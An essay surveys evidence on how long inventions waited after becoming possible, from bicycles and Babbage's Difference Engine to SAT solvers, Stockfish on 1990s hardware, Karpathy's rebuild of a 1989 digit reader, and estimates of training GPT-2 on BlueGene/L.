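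His case for the tyre is weaker. He argues that inflatable tyres must have been crucial because riders put up with the dangerous penny-farthing, whose large wheel absorbed bumps. But the safety bicycle could evidently sell without them, since it succeeded commercially in 1885, three years before Dunlop's tyre. The tyre then drove out the penny-farthing by removing its last advantage, a smoother ride.

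Crawford rejects roads as the main explanation. People can ride on dirt and on pavements, and roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists campaigned for better ones. But his own account suggests that roads mattered more for the early machine. Riders in 1818 presumably rode on the pavements because the streets were rutted or cobbled, and the resentment this caused helped end the fad.

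The availability of horses explains little of the bicycle's late arrival, since a bicycle cost less to buy and nothing to feed. Drais had started on human-powered vehicles by 1813, three years before the failed harvests that led to the horse shortage some people have suggested he was responding to. Demand may have depended on a middle class with money to spare, because peasants could not afford a bicycle and aristocrats had carriages.

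In 2019 Crawford concluded that the right design for the bicycle was not obvious, that better materials and manufacturing were probably necessary for commercial success, and that the deepest causes were economic and cultural. By 2022, in the Roots of Progress essay on when to be surprised, he no longer found the delay puzzling and attributed it mainly to materials, manufacturing and the size of the market. His evidence supports that explanation for the bicycle of the 1880s, though it doesn't show how much each factor mattered. It does not explain why nobody is known to have tried two wheels before 1817, though inventors had by then been designing human-powered carriages for four centuries. Crawford suggests that they copied the horse and carriage instead of the horse and rider. Some readers proposed that people did not expect a two-wheeler to balance, but he doubts this because people had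 long balanced on horses and in canoes. He also points out that an invention without a market may leave no trace, so someone may have built a two-wheeler earlier and given it up.

### Mapping all the dependencies

Crawford worked through one machine by hand. Fortier-Dubois has tried to record the ancestry of every major technology in his historical tech tree, named after the charts of discoveries in the *Civilization* games. It is technically a directed acyclic graph, he explains. Each technology is a point, an arrow runs from an earlier technology to a later one that grew out of it, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. If every arrow marked a true prerequisite and none were missing, a computer could apply the procedure to the whole of history by finding the most recent technology with an arrow into each point.

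The tree is far from that complete. It had over 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections when Fortier-Dubois described it in Asterisk, and 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections when Downes (2025) recommended it in *Historical Tech Tree*. That is fewer than 1.2 connections per technology, although the bicycle alone needs at least half a dozen. Fortier-Dubois relied mainly on Wikipedia, left out most small improvements, and expects big omissions remain.

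On Hacker News, where louisfd94 posted *Historical Tech Tree*, the reader wongarsu complained that the tree understates metallurgy and precision machining, so the gas turbine appears without depending on anything earlier. Taken literally, that means the gas turbine could have been built in the Stone Age. The bicycle seems to have been delayed by the lack of better steel and more exact machining, but these improved gradually, so they are hard to enter as a single dated invention. In a copy of the discussion, another reader, mwkaufma, noticed that nothing in the tree descends from Chinese writing and suspected a Western bias in the sources.

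Other arrows in the tree are not prerequisites. According to beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, the connections include improvements and inspirations. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen to build a camera that took several pictures in quick succession, Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's, and Marey's probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera of 1891. But a film camera doesn't need a revolver, so treating these arrows as prerequisites would wrongly rule out any film camera before Colt's revolver.

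By default, Fortier-Dubois dates an invention to its first practical version, so the bicycle appears at 1885. He dates ancient and medieval technologies to the earliest known evidence, which may be centuries after people began to use them. Dating a prerequisite too late makes the wait for an invention that depends on it look shorter than it was, while dating the invention itself too late makes the wait look longer.

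### Potter's survey of major inventions

Crawford suggested that a graduate student could model waiting times for inventions and pick out the outliers. Brian Potter's *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026) is a rough attempt at something similar. For an earlier essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter had listed about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history. For the new survey, which seems to use the same list, he asked Claude when each invention could first have been made, and Claude estimated dates for 166 of them.

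Each invention has two dates, an "earliest plausible" one, which is generous about what people of the time could have done, and a more cautious "earliest straightforward" one. Counting from the plausible date, 107 of the 166 inventions (64 percent) appeared within 50 years. Counting from the straightforward date, 150 (90 percent) did, and more than half appeared within ten years. Thirty inventions appeared more than a century after their plausible date, eight of them more than a thousand years after.

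Waits also became shorter. The 30 longest-delayed inventions include 29 of the 106 made before 1900 but only one of the 60 made later. Every invention after 1900 came within 50 years of its straightforward date, and three quarters came within ten. Potter concludes that people have become quicker to notice and exploit opportunities.

Waits may have become shorter partly because more inventions depend on recent ones. An invention of 1950 that needs electronics can't have waited longer than electronics had existed. Average waits would therefore shrink even if inventors were no more alert than before. The electronic inventions in the survey have the shortest average wait, which fits this explanation, but it would also fit a fast-moving industry with many engineers looking for its next product.

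Claude also judged whether science or technology had been the obstacle, and it was technology far more often. The transistor had to wait for the quantum theory of how electrons behave in solids, and radio had to wait for Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of electromagnetic waves. The turbojet had to wait for better compressors and heat-resistant steels.

Potter examined the longest waits himself. Several were for medical inventions, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and the hypodermic needle. He suggests that the needle had little use until there was something worth injecting, such as morphine, which chemists first isolated in 1804. With anaesthesia, trial and error was dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose. An inventor who could only have learned the right dose that way lacked a safe way to find it, as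 well as the idea.

Other waits are long because the list uses a crude early version of the invention instead of a useful one. It includes Drais's two-wheeler, the dandy horse, which Claude thought people could have built in antiquity. It also includes the ballpoint pen that John Loud devised in 1888, which worked badly and did not sell. László Bíró usually gets the credit for a useful ballpoint, in 1938. An early zip fastener and an early sound recorder raise the same problem. A crude version needs fewer and older parts than a useful one, so it could have come much earlier, but that would have made little difference to anybody. Claude did note that useful bicycles and ballpoints had to wait until much later, but the crude versions are still counted as long waits, so the count is somewhat too high.

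Potter thinks the safety pin, Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes and James Neilson's hot blast, which preheated the air for an iron furnace, may be useful inventions that came late only because nobody happened to think of them sooner. He allows that there may have been good reasons for these delays too.

### What a language model's estimate is worth

Potter calls the results "an AI's best guess" and says he would not swear to their accuracy, but he thinks the answers are probably mostly good. Tabarrok says Potter has put the prompt and output for each invention online, so a specialist can check any entry. Few historians know enough to date the prerequisites of 166 inventions in medicine, metallurgy and electronics, and a panel of specialists would probably apply slightly different standards to different inventions.

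But an entry from Claude does not by itself meet Crawford's standard of proof. A language model learns from what people have written, and writers on the history of technology tend to explain an invention by whatever came just before it. A model trained on many accounts of how the light engine made the airplane possible is likely to give the light engine as the last prerequisite. For well-documented inventions, this would make the wait between the last prerequisite and the invention look too short. For simple objects, the wait could look too long, because few people have written about what it takes to make a smooth axle, and a model that misses the bearings will date the last prerequisite for a wooden two-wheeler to antiquity.

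Such errors would not cancel out across 166 inventions, because they come from the same habits in the same sources. Agreement with the tech tree would be weak evidence of accuracy, since both projects started from Wikipedia. A better check is to compare Claude's estimates with specialists' judgments of individual inventions. The American Institute of Physics, for example, holds that scientists could already have built a laser in the 1930s, although the first one dates from 1960. The historian Joan Bromberg found that the ingredients of the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Delays of that length are compatible with Claude's finding that no straightforward wait after 1900 exceeded 50 years, but two cases are a weak test, and both are at the long end of Claude's distribution.

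The list also limits what we can learn from the survey. It includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out anything that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet. It also includes only important inventions, and Crawford expects the longest waits for niche products.

If the estimates are roughly right, the claimed 14-year wait for GPT-2, from 2005 to 2019, would put it among the slowest quarter of the inventions after 1900 by the straightforward date, though well inside the range. This assumes that the BlueGene/L of 2005 was the last prerequisite, and each year of error in that date would change the wait by a year.

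## Running today's methods on old machines

A list of prerequisites can be incomplete. Running the modern method on the old machine avoids this problem for hardware, because the test fails if the machine lacks something the method needs, even if nobody thought to list it.

Running today's method on an old machine is enough to show whether the old hardware allowed the capability. To measure how much hardware and better methods each contributed to later progress, researchers need four tests, running both the old and new methods on both old and new hardware.

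### The two-by-two design

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares all four pairings of old and new programs with old and new machines. The programs solve a kind of logic puzzle called SAT, short for satisfiability. A SAT puzzle is a set of conditions on statements that can be true or false, such as "A or B is true", "A is false or C is true" and "B and C are not both true". The program has to find values that meet every condition, or show that there are none. In this example, A and C can be true and B false. Each extra statement doubles the number of ways to assign true and false, so a puzzle with a hundred statements has about 10^30 of them.

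In the early 1990s, the leading programs that searched systematically guessed a value, worked out what followed from it, and went back when they reached a contradiction. Their successors also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a condition that forbids that combination, so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

The researchers chose three programs written between 1996 and 2003 and three written between 2016 and 2019. They gave each program 200 puzzles and 15 minutes per puzzle, on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. The table gives the average share of puzzles solved.

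| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The total gain is 69.2 percentage points. If we change the computer first, the new computer adds 13.7 points and the new programs then add 55.5. If we change the programs first, they add 20.5 points and the new computer then adds 48.7. The new computer accounts for 20 percent of the gain when it comes first and 70 percent when it comes second.

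The order matters because the two improvements help each other. New hardware alone adds 13.7 points and new programs alone add 20.5, which makes 34.2. The remaining 35 points, about half the total, appear only when a new program runs on a new computer. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction. Averaging the two orders gives hardware 31 points and programs 38, but this divides the interaction equally between them, and nothing in the data supports an equal split.

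The relevant figure for whether something could have come earlier is the 46.8 percent of puzzles that new programs solved on the old computer, not the split. With the programs of 2019, someone in 1999 could have solved nearly twice as many of them, but far fewer than 95 percent.

### How much depends on the choice of programs

The averages hide large differences between programs. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 puzzles on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of better hardware barely helped it. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. An experimenter who tested only one of them would have reached a very different estimate of hardware's contribution depending on which one they chose.

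Fichte and colleagues also counted how many puzzles at least one program in each group could solve. The old programs on the new computer and the new programs on the old computer tied at 124. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, with a slight advantage for algorithms, but warned that other puzzles or programs might give a different result.

A method can look better than it is because its program was written more skilfully. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. Knuth's version of the older method, with a step that simplifies the puzzle first, solved 45 puzzles on the 2019 computer, while his version of the newer method solved 31 on the 1999 computer. The newer hardware made more difference than the newer method in this comparison,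 although the two together solved 104.

The old computer was also not set up as it would have been in 1999. It ran an operating system from 2019, and the researchers used a modern compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. This modern software needed a machine with at least 1 GB of memory, which ruled out the Pentium II of 1998 and so determined how far back the test could go. The researchers then limited each program to 512 MB, because Intel machines of about 2002 rarely had more. Allowing some programs 1 GB made very little difference.

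MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition for such programs, solved the most puzzles on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, 29 fewer than Glucose from 2016. The researchers suspect that MapleSat19's developers tuned it to modern hardware. If so, a version adapted to the old computer might have done better, and the test understates what 1999 hardware allowed. The researchers did not want to invite such adaptations, because nobody would do the same for the old programs.

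### Slowing Stockfish down

The claim that a 1994 desktop could have played chess at Kasparov's level concerns one of the four combinations, a new program on an old machine. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference d between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points that the stronger one should win, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

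A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent, and one rated 400 points higher about 91 percent.

*Measuring hardware overhang* slowed Stockfish 8 by limiting how many positions it could examine, then played 10,000 games between faster and slower versions of it and several older programs. The paper also estimated which real computer would have matched each version's speed. Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 at tournament speed on a 2019 computer and about 3,000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997. It reached Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, just under the roughly 70 million of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. The paper estimated the hardware overhang at a little over ten years at its widest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

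The number of instructions a chip can carry out per second is a rough guide to how fast it plays chess. In July 2021 the same author published *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the number of positions Stockfish examines per second on each machine. The starting point was a rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on an AMD chip at 40 moves in 15 minutes, which works out at about 17.5 million positions per move. The author then repeatedly halved the thinking time, played the faster version against the slower one, and subtracted the difference in strength. These are some of the results:

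| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Cutting the computation by a factor of 16 loses about 100 points when starting from the top of the table, but about 900 when starting from 68,000 positions. A good method can make up for a slow computer only if the computer is still fast enough to look far enough ahead.

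The author concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997, three years later than the original post's estimate. Ordinary PC programs reached it in about 2006. AI Impacts gives the same year, when a rating list put the program Rybka at 2,902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, at 2,851. The revised overhang is therefore about nine years.

However, the figures in the post suggest an earlier date than 1997. Interpolating between rows of the table, I estimate that matching Kasparov's rating of 2,850 takes roughly 80,000 positions per move. The post lists a Pentium 75 from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second, so it would need about 13 seconds per move, while serious tournaments allow about three minutes. Even a 386 from 1989, at 1,000 positions a second, would need only 80 seconds. The author warns that the match between speeds and years could be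 wrong by a factor of a few, and that Stockfish needed recompiling to run on very old chips.

The rating scale is another source of error, because Stockfish's 3,302 comes from games against other programs and may not be equivalent to the same rating earned against people. A good desktop computer of the mid-to-late 1990s could probably have played at the champion's level with Stockfish 8, but neither post is precise enough to determine whether 1994 or 1997 is the better estimate.

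The result also depends on which modern program we choose. In the discussion under the post, the author added similar tests with Houdini 3, a strong program from 2013. If its full-speed rating was about 3,200, as the author thought likely, Houdini needed about 370,000 positions per move to reach 2,850, more than four times as many as Stockfish 8. Programs can count positions differently, so the ratio is approximate.

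### An old chess program on new hardware

The missing combination was an old program on a new machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a convincing set of experiments, hoping to learn how easy it is to improve software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by the person who ran the Stockfish tests, was a response.

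The author wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but its versions from before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software, so the author used Rebel 6 instead. Rebel 6 came from a series of programs that had been among the strongest since 1980. On a modern computer, it lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish 14. The faster computer didn't close the gap, but the gap's size can't be calculated from this result because the rating formula only works if the weaker player scores something.

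A narrower test compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, a good home computer became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the old version 8 times as much computation raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, a method that tends to exaggerate differences. The author therefore concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better algorithms the rest.

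This puts the hardware first, the order that gave hardware its smaller share in the SAT experiment. To find out whether the order has the same effect in chess, someone would have to run Stockfish 13 on the 2013 computer as well. The author found that the old version needed about 32 times as much computation, or five doublings, to match the new one on equal terms. Faster hardware supplied another three doublings, so it accounts for three of the eight, or 38 percent. Counting in doublings makes the order irrelevant if the new version is worth five doublings at every speed, but the author tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

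### Memory, neural networks and tuning

The original Stockfish test allowed the program 1 GB of memory, which almost no 486 would have had. This matters little, because a chess program uses most of its memory to store positions it has already examined, and changing the amount moves Stockfish's rating by only a few points. The later tests used 128 MB, which a 486 could have had, although few did.

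Chess programs that score positions with a large neural network do worse on old machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated that Leela Chess Zero, one such program, would have rated about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 would have needed only half the computing power to reach that rating. Larger networks might not have run at all, since older 32-bit processors can use at most 4 GB of memory. An overhang measured with one method therefore may not apply to another, and a capability that depends on a large network may have little or no overhang.

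A more serious objection is that people used modern computers to make Stockfish good. According to a discussion under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, some with only 30 seconds for the whole game. The post lists a 2021 chip that examines 71 million positions a second, about 11,500 times as many as the 1995 Pentium 75. Test games that take an hour on the 2021 chip would have taken about 16 months on the Pentium. Programmers in 1995 could have used shorter games or more computers, but they could not have tested every small change this way.

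This weakens the claim that only an idea was missing, but not the claim that the desktop could have run the program.

The tests may also understate what the old machines could do. Stockfish's developers test it at a few million positions per move, and the author thinks nobody optimises it for far fewer. A version adapted to a 486 would probably have played better on it.

### Babbage's engine

When an inventor had the idea but may have lacked the hardware, we can sometimes test whether hardware was the obstacle by building the invention. Charles Babbage spent more than a decade on a mechanical calculator called the Difference Engine but never completed it. Many historians have blamed the workshops of his day, which they thought could not make parts precisely enough.

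Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, designed between 1847 and 1849, would have produced mathematical tables by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and those gaps grow by 2 each time. The next gap is therefore 9, and adding it to 16 gives the next square, 25. The design used 31-digit numbers and seven levels of such differences.

In 1985 the Science Museum in London began a project to build Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2. *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993), by Doron Swade, the curator who led the work, describes how colleagues measured parts that Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, had made for an earlier engine. The parts matched each other to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. The museum used modern machine tools but made no part more precisely than Babbage could have. In November 1991 the engine calculated the first 100 seventh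 powers without a mistake.

The most serious error in the drawings was in the mechanism for carrying a one to the next digit, which could not work because its wheels turned the wrong way. Swade's colleague Allan Bromley solved this by mirror-reversing some of the parts. The team limited itself to solutions that Babbage had used elsewhere. In a talk at Stanford, *Babbage Difference Engine #2* (1999), Swade argued that Babbage would have run into the same problems as soon as he took the drawings to a workshop. This is reasonable, but the museum still tested a corrected design, and Babbage would have needed time and money to correct it himself.

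The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that precision did not limit Babbage, and that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with his failure as technology. The evidence on precision is strong, but the reconstruction is much weaker evidence about economics, because its builders did not make the parts as Clement would have. They ordered 4,000 parts from 46 subcontractors, who used computer-controlled machines and delivered in six months. Clement took about ten years to make some 11,000. At his pace, 4,000 parts would have taken between three and four years, and the printer Babbage also designed has about 4,000 more.

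Even the modern parts were not interchangeable, and the engineers had to adjust them by a few thousandths of an inch. Swade (2000) recalls in *The building of a time machine* that a small test section took four years instead of the one the museum expected. He puts the cost of the engine without its printer at just under £300,000, while Tech Monitor reported in 1991 that the whole project cost £750,000. We can't infer from either figure what Clement would have charged to make the same parts with his tools. The best guide is Babbage's first engine, on which the government had spent £17,470 by 1834 for fewer than half the parts. For comparison, a steam locomotive cost £784 in 1831.

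Better evidence comes from people who built such machines at the time. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard read about Babbage's work and completed a working difference engine in 1843, using a wooden frame and simple tools. According to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*, it handled three levels of differences, and two larger metal engines followed in 1853 and 1859. The 1853 engine sold for £1,000. Victorian workshops could therefore build a less capable machine than Babbage's at a far lower price.

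The computer scientist Maurice Wilkes, in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* (1991), writes that both metal engines worked as their makers intended but soon fell out of use. He suggests that they were too specialised, or more trouble than they were worth. A successful reconstruction can rule out a lack of precision as the obstacle without showing whether anyone would have wanted the machine.

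### The digit reader of 1989

With neural networks, researchers can examine what changed more closely by rebuilding an old one and adding modern methods one at a time. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of about 9,760 weights to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training on 7,291 small images took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of 2,007 images not used in training.

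In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit-recognition network. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a newer collection to the same size. His copy trained on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989, and made 82 mistakes. He then kept the network the same size and added later methods one after another.

| Version | Passes through the images | Mistakes |
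|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| With a newer measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| With a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| With images shifted by up to one pixel at random | 60 | 43 |
| With some neurons switched off at random in training, and a simpler formula for each neuron's output | 80 | 32 |

The last version made about 60 percent fewer mistakes than the rebuilt original. Karpathy estimated that training it on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost 12 days, and that reading a digit would have taken no longer than before. So the computer of 1989 could have supported a much better digit reader. Others can check the rebuild by running the student exercises in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

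Karpathy also trained on 50,000 images instead of 7,291, which allows another two-by-two comparison, with data in place of hardware. More images alone reduced the mistakes from 82 to 54, and the newer methods alone reduced them to 32. If the two gains added up, only 4 mistakes would remain, but 24 remained with both changes. The gains overlap because both changes mainly stop the network from memorising its training images. The interaction was positive in the SAT experiment and negative here, so one cannot assume that new methods and new resources will reinforce each other.

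Karpathy knew which methods to try. The five versions in the table take about 14 minutes in total on a laptop, and would have taken about four weeks at the speed of the 1989 workstation. He also tried several things that didn't help, including a small version of the transformer design. A researcher in 1989 would have had to invent each method and test it along with many that failed, and each attempt would have taken days. Karpathy thought that even with his knowledge he would soon have needed a bigger computer to improve the 1989 network much further.

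### Small language models on old computers

A demonstration of a modern model writing text on an old PC would show that the PC could run the model, not that it could have trained it. Memory is the first limit. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take 6 GB at four bytes each, more than a 32-bit processor can use at once. A 2002 PC with 512 MB could hold a network about a twelfth of that size. It could run a larger one by loading pieces from disk in turn, but very slowly.

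A small enough language model would fit on a much older machine. A network with one million weights needs 4 MB, and producing one word takes roughly two FLOPs per weight. At ten million FLOPs a second, roughly the speed of a mid-1990s PC, it could write about five words a second. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per word, so one pass through a text of 100 million words would take the same PC nearly two years.

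## Calculating what old machines could have trained

The calculation behind the estimate showing that a mid-1990s PC would need nearly two years to train on 100 million words can also test the claim that BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2. It takes only a few lines, but its inputs are often guesses, and it ignores some things a successful run needs.

### The formulas for time and cost

The size of a training run comes either from counting the arithmetic or from the hardware that did it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains both methods. For a language model like GPT-2, the count is approximately

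FLOPs needed = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes

A token is a word or part of a word, and a pass is one run through the whole training text. The 6 is the sum of two FLOPs per parameter to make a prediction and about four more for training.

When developers disclose only their hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization (the share of peak speed that a real job achieves). It treats estimates based on reported details as accurate to within a factor of 3, and those based mostly on guesses as accurate to within a factor of 31.

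Real jobs run below full speed, so the formula for the time includes utilization:

time = FLOPs needed / (peak speed × utilization)

Processors run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from other processors. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of that peak.

For the cost, we divide everything the owner spends on a machine by all the useful work it does before it is scrapped:

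cost per FLOP = (purchase price + lifetime × power × electricity price) / (lifetime × peak speed × utilization)

This calculation charges a job only for the part of the machine's life it uses. The resulting price is fair for someone who can rent the machine or sell the remaining time, but far too low for someone who has to buy the machine for one job.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

OpenAI did not publish how much computation GPT-2 took, so Dynomight collected four estimates. Some people online claim, without evidence, that training took about two days on 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips, which would be about 8 × 10^20 FLOPs. A formula like the one above gives 1.9 × 10^20 for a single pass through the text, but OpenAI used several passes. The developers of Gopher, another language model, used about 2.5 × 10^21 to train a network of GPT-2's size on 14 times as much text. The fourth estimate is also 2.5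 × 10^21, but Dynomight could not find out how it was calculated. Dynomight settled on 10^21.

Most of the disagreement is about the number of passes. Fourteen passes at 1.9 × 10^20 each come to about 2.7 × 10^21, so the high estimate corresponds to roughly 13 or 14 passes and Dynomight's figure to about five. Even the figure for one pass may be too high, because it implies 21 billion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, 40 gigabytes of English text would hold only about 10 billion.

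Dynomight divided 10^21 FLOPs by 2.8 × 10^14 FLOPs a second, BlueGene/L's speed after an expansion in 2005, and got 41 days. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), an edition of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists that speed as 280.6 trillion FLOPs a second, measured on the ranking's standard problem, a huge set of simultaneous equations. It lists a peak of 367 trillion, so the 41 days assume 76 percent utilization. The table shows how long the job would take with other assumptions.

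| FLOPs needed | 76% of peak | 50% of peak | 25% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^20 | 8 days | 12 days | 24 days |
| 10^21 | 41 days | 63 days | 126 days |
| 2.5 × 10^21 | 103 days | 158 days | 315 days |

Training a network and solving the ranking's equations both mainly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, so good programmers might have got above 50 percent. But supercomputer makers had years of practice at the test, and nobody had trained a network this way. For a first attempt, 25 percent is a more reasonable assumption, which makes Dynomight's "few weeks" about four months.

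The training time also depends on the month chosen. In June 2005, according to TOP500, BlueGene/L had half as many processors as it had that November and reached 136.8 trillion FLOPs a second. At that speed, 10^21 FLOPs would have taken 85 days. At 25 percent of the machine's peak speed, they would have taken 252 days.

Dynomight's price for BlueGene/L, $290 million, is too high. *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002), from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory (LLNL) that housed the machine, shows that the $290 million contract covered two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Purple. IBM's announcement, carried by WhatTheyThink (2002), valued the contract for both at $216 million to $267 million. If we use $290 million as an upper limit and assume BlueGene/L had a life of seven years, the 126-day run would use 5 percent of that life, or about $14 million. The machine drew 1,433 kilowatts, so electricity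 at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour would add only about $260,000.

Language researchers of the time worked on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI lists a language model from January 2005 that took 1.2 × 10^14 FLOPs on one processor. BlueGene/L could have done that in under half a second. Epoch AI's largest language model of 2007 took 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs on 1,500 processors, or about 83 minutes of BlueGene/L's time. Neither project was unusually small for its time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a trend to 19 notable systems from 1952 to 2010, and it reached only about 2 × 10^14 FLOPs at the end.

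### Memory, links and number format

A machine can be fast enough for a job but unable to do it for other reasons. *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, by Gara, Blumrich and colleagues at IBM, describes BlueGene/L in enough detail to check the most likely obstacles. The full machine had 65,536 nodes, each with two processors and 512 megabytes of memory, for a total of 32 terabytes of memory.

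GPT-2's weights take up 6 gigabytes. A common training method also stores the latest adjustment and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 24 gigabytes. That is less than a thousandth of the machine's memory but 48 times what one node could hold, so programmers would have had to split the network across many nodes. They might have run 512 copies of GPT-2 at once, each spread over 128 nodes and reading a different stretch of text.

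The nodes would also have had to exchange numbers at every step. If the network processed half a million tokens between adjustments, the whole machine would spend about 49 seconds on the arithmetic for each step at 25 percent of peak speed. Each node would then send about 94 megabytes to combine the adjustments from all 512 copies. This would take about half a second over one of the node's six links to its neighbours, each of which carried 175 megabytes a second in each direction.

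Traffic within each copy would be heavier. GPT-2 has 48 layers, and each layer outputs 1,600 numbers per token. If 128 nodes share every layer, they have to combine their partial results several times per layer. By a rough count, each node would send about 2.5 gigabytes per step, which would take 14 seconds over one link and less if programmers spread the traffic over all six. The links would have slowed training somewhat but would not have made it impossible.

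BlueGene/L was well suited to this kind of work because its links were fast for such slow processors. A node could send and receive 2.1 gigabytes a second and had a peak of 5.6 billion FLOPs a second, so it could move about 0.4 bytes for every FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, which companies use to train current models, can move 900 gigabytes a second between neighbouring chips but performs up to 990 trillion FLOPs a second, so it moves about 0.0009 bytes per FLOP, some 400 times less.

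BlueGene/L also had a separate network for adding up numbers across the whole machine, but it handled only whole numbers. Gara and colleagues explain that programs adding decimals had to use the network twice, first to find the largest exponent and then to add the aligned digits. For some jobs, the engineers expected one of each node's two processors to only handle messages. If training GPT-2 had needed this, the machine's peak arithmetic speed would have halved, which is another reason to prefer 25 percent to 76.

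Number format made little difference to peak speed in 2005. Recent chips are much faster with short, imprecise numbers than with long ones, and neural networks work well with short ones. BlueGene/L's processors peaked at 2.8 billion FLOPs a second with either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 32-bit numbers to train GPT-2 would still have halved the memory and data traffic.

Some of the 65,536 nodes would almost certainly have failed over four months. IBM planned for this by having programs regularly save their progress to disk, so that after a failure operators could restart a job on working nodes. GPT-2's weights and running averages come to 18 gigabytes. In the configuration Gara and colleagues describe, the machine could exchange more than a terabit a second with its file system, so saving the 18 gigabytes would have taken less than a second at full speed.

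None of these checks reveals a fatal obstacle, but splitting the network and scheduling its messages would have required a large amount of specialised software that nobody had written by 2005.

### Forty gigabytes of text

The calculation also assumes that someone has the training text. OpenAI used Reddit to choose pages, but in 2005 Reddit was too new for anyone to do that.

Text was plentiful, though. In August 2006 Google announced that it had counted word sequences in about a trillion words of public web pages. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text probably hold 7 or 8 billion words, less than a hundredth as many. Any company with a search engine had to collect pages on that scale. Researchers outside such companies could buy the English Gigaword collection, released in 2003, which had about 4 million newswire articles. These contained about 1.8 billion words, perhaps a quarter as many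 as GPT-2's training text.

The quality of the text is harder to settle. Without something like Reddit's votes to pick out good pages, a sample of the web contains a lot of spam, menus and repeated text. In 2005 a search company could have used its own rankings, which depend partly on how many other pages link to a page. Others could have combined newswire with out-of-copyright books and the early Wikipedia. A model trained mostly on news would probably have written good news stories but been worse at imitating recipes or arguments between strangers.

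A search company could therefore very likely have assembled 40 gigabytes of decent English in 2005. A university group would have had to crawl the web itself or use a smaller, less varied collection of text. The machine was in a weapons laboratory and the text was in search companies, so a project would have needed the organisation and money to bring the two together.

### GPT-4 on graphics cards from 2012

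Epoch AI has made a similar calculation for a much larger model and a later date. AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580s, NVIDIA graphics cards sold for gaming. Epoch AI used its simulator of large training runs to find the largest run possible in three months on cards of this type, ignoring cost but keeping utilization at or above 80 percent of what the card could achieve. The result was 10^26 FLOPs on about 16 million cards, which would have cost about $5 billion at around $300 each.

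The simulator assumes the work is divided in three ways at once. The developers would run 1,024 copies of the network on different stretches of text, cut the layers of each copy into 32 groups, and split the arithmetic of each group among 512 cards, which takes 16.8 million cards in total. At peak speed, these cards could do about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOPs in three months, so the result assumes they average roughly 48 percent of peak.

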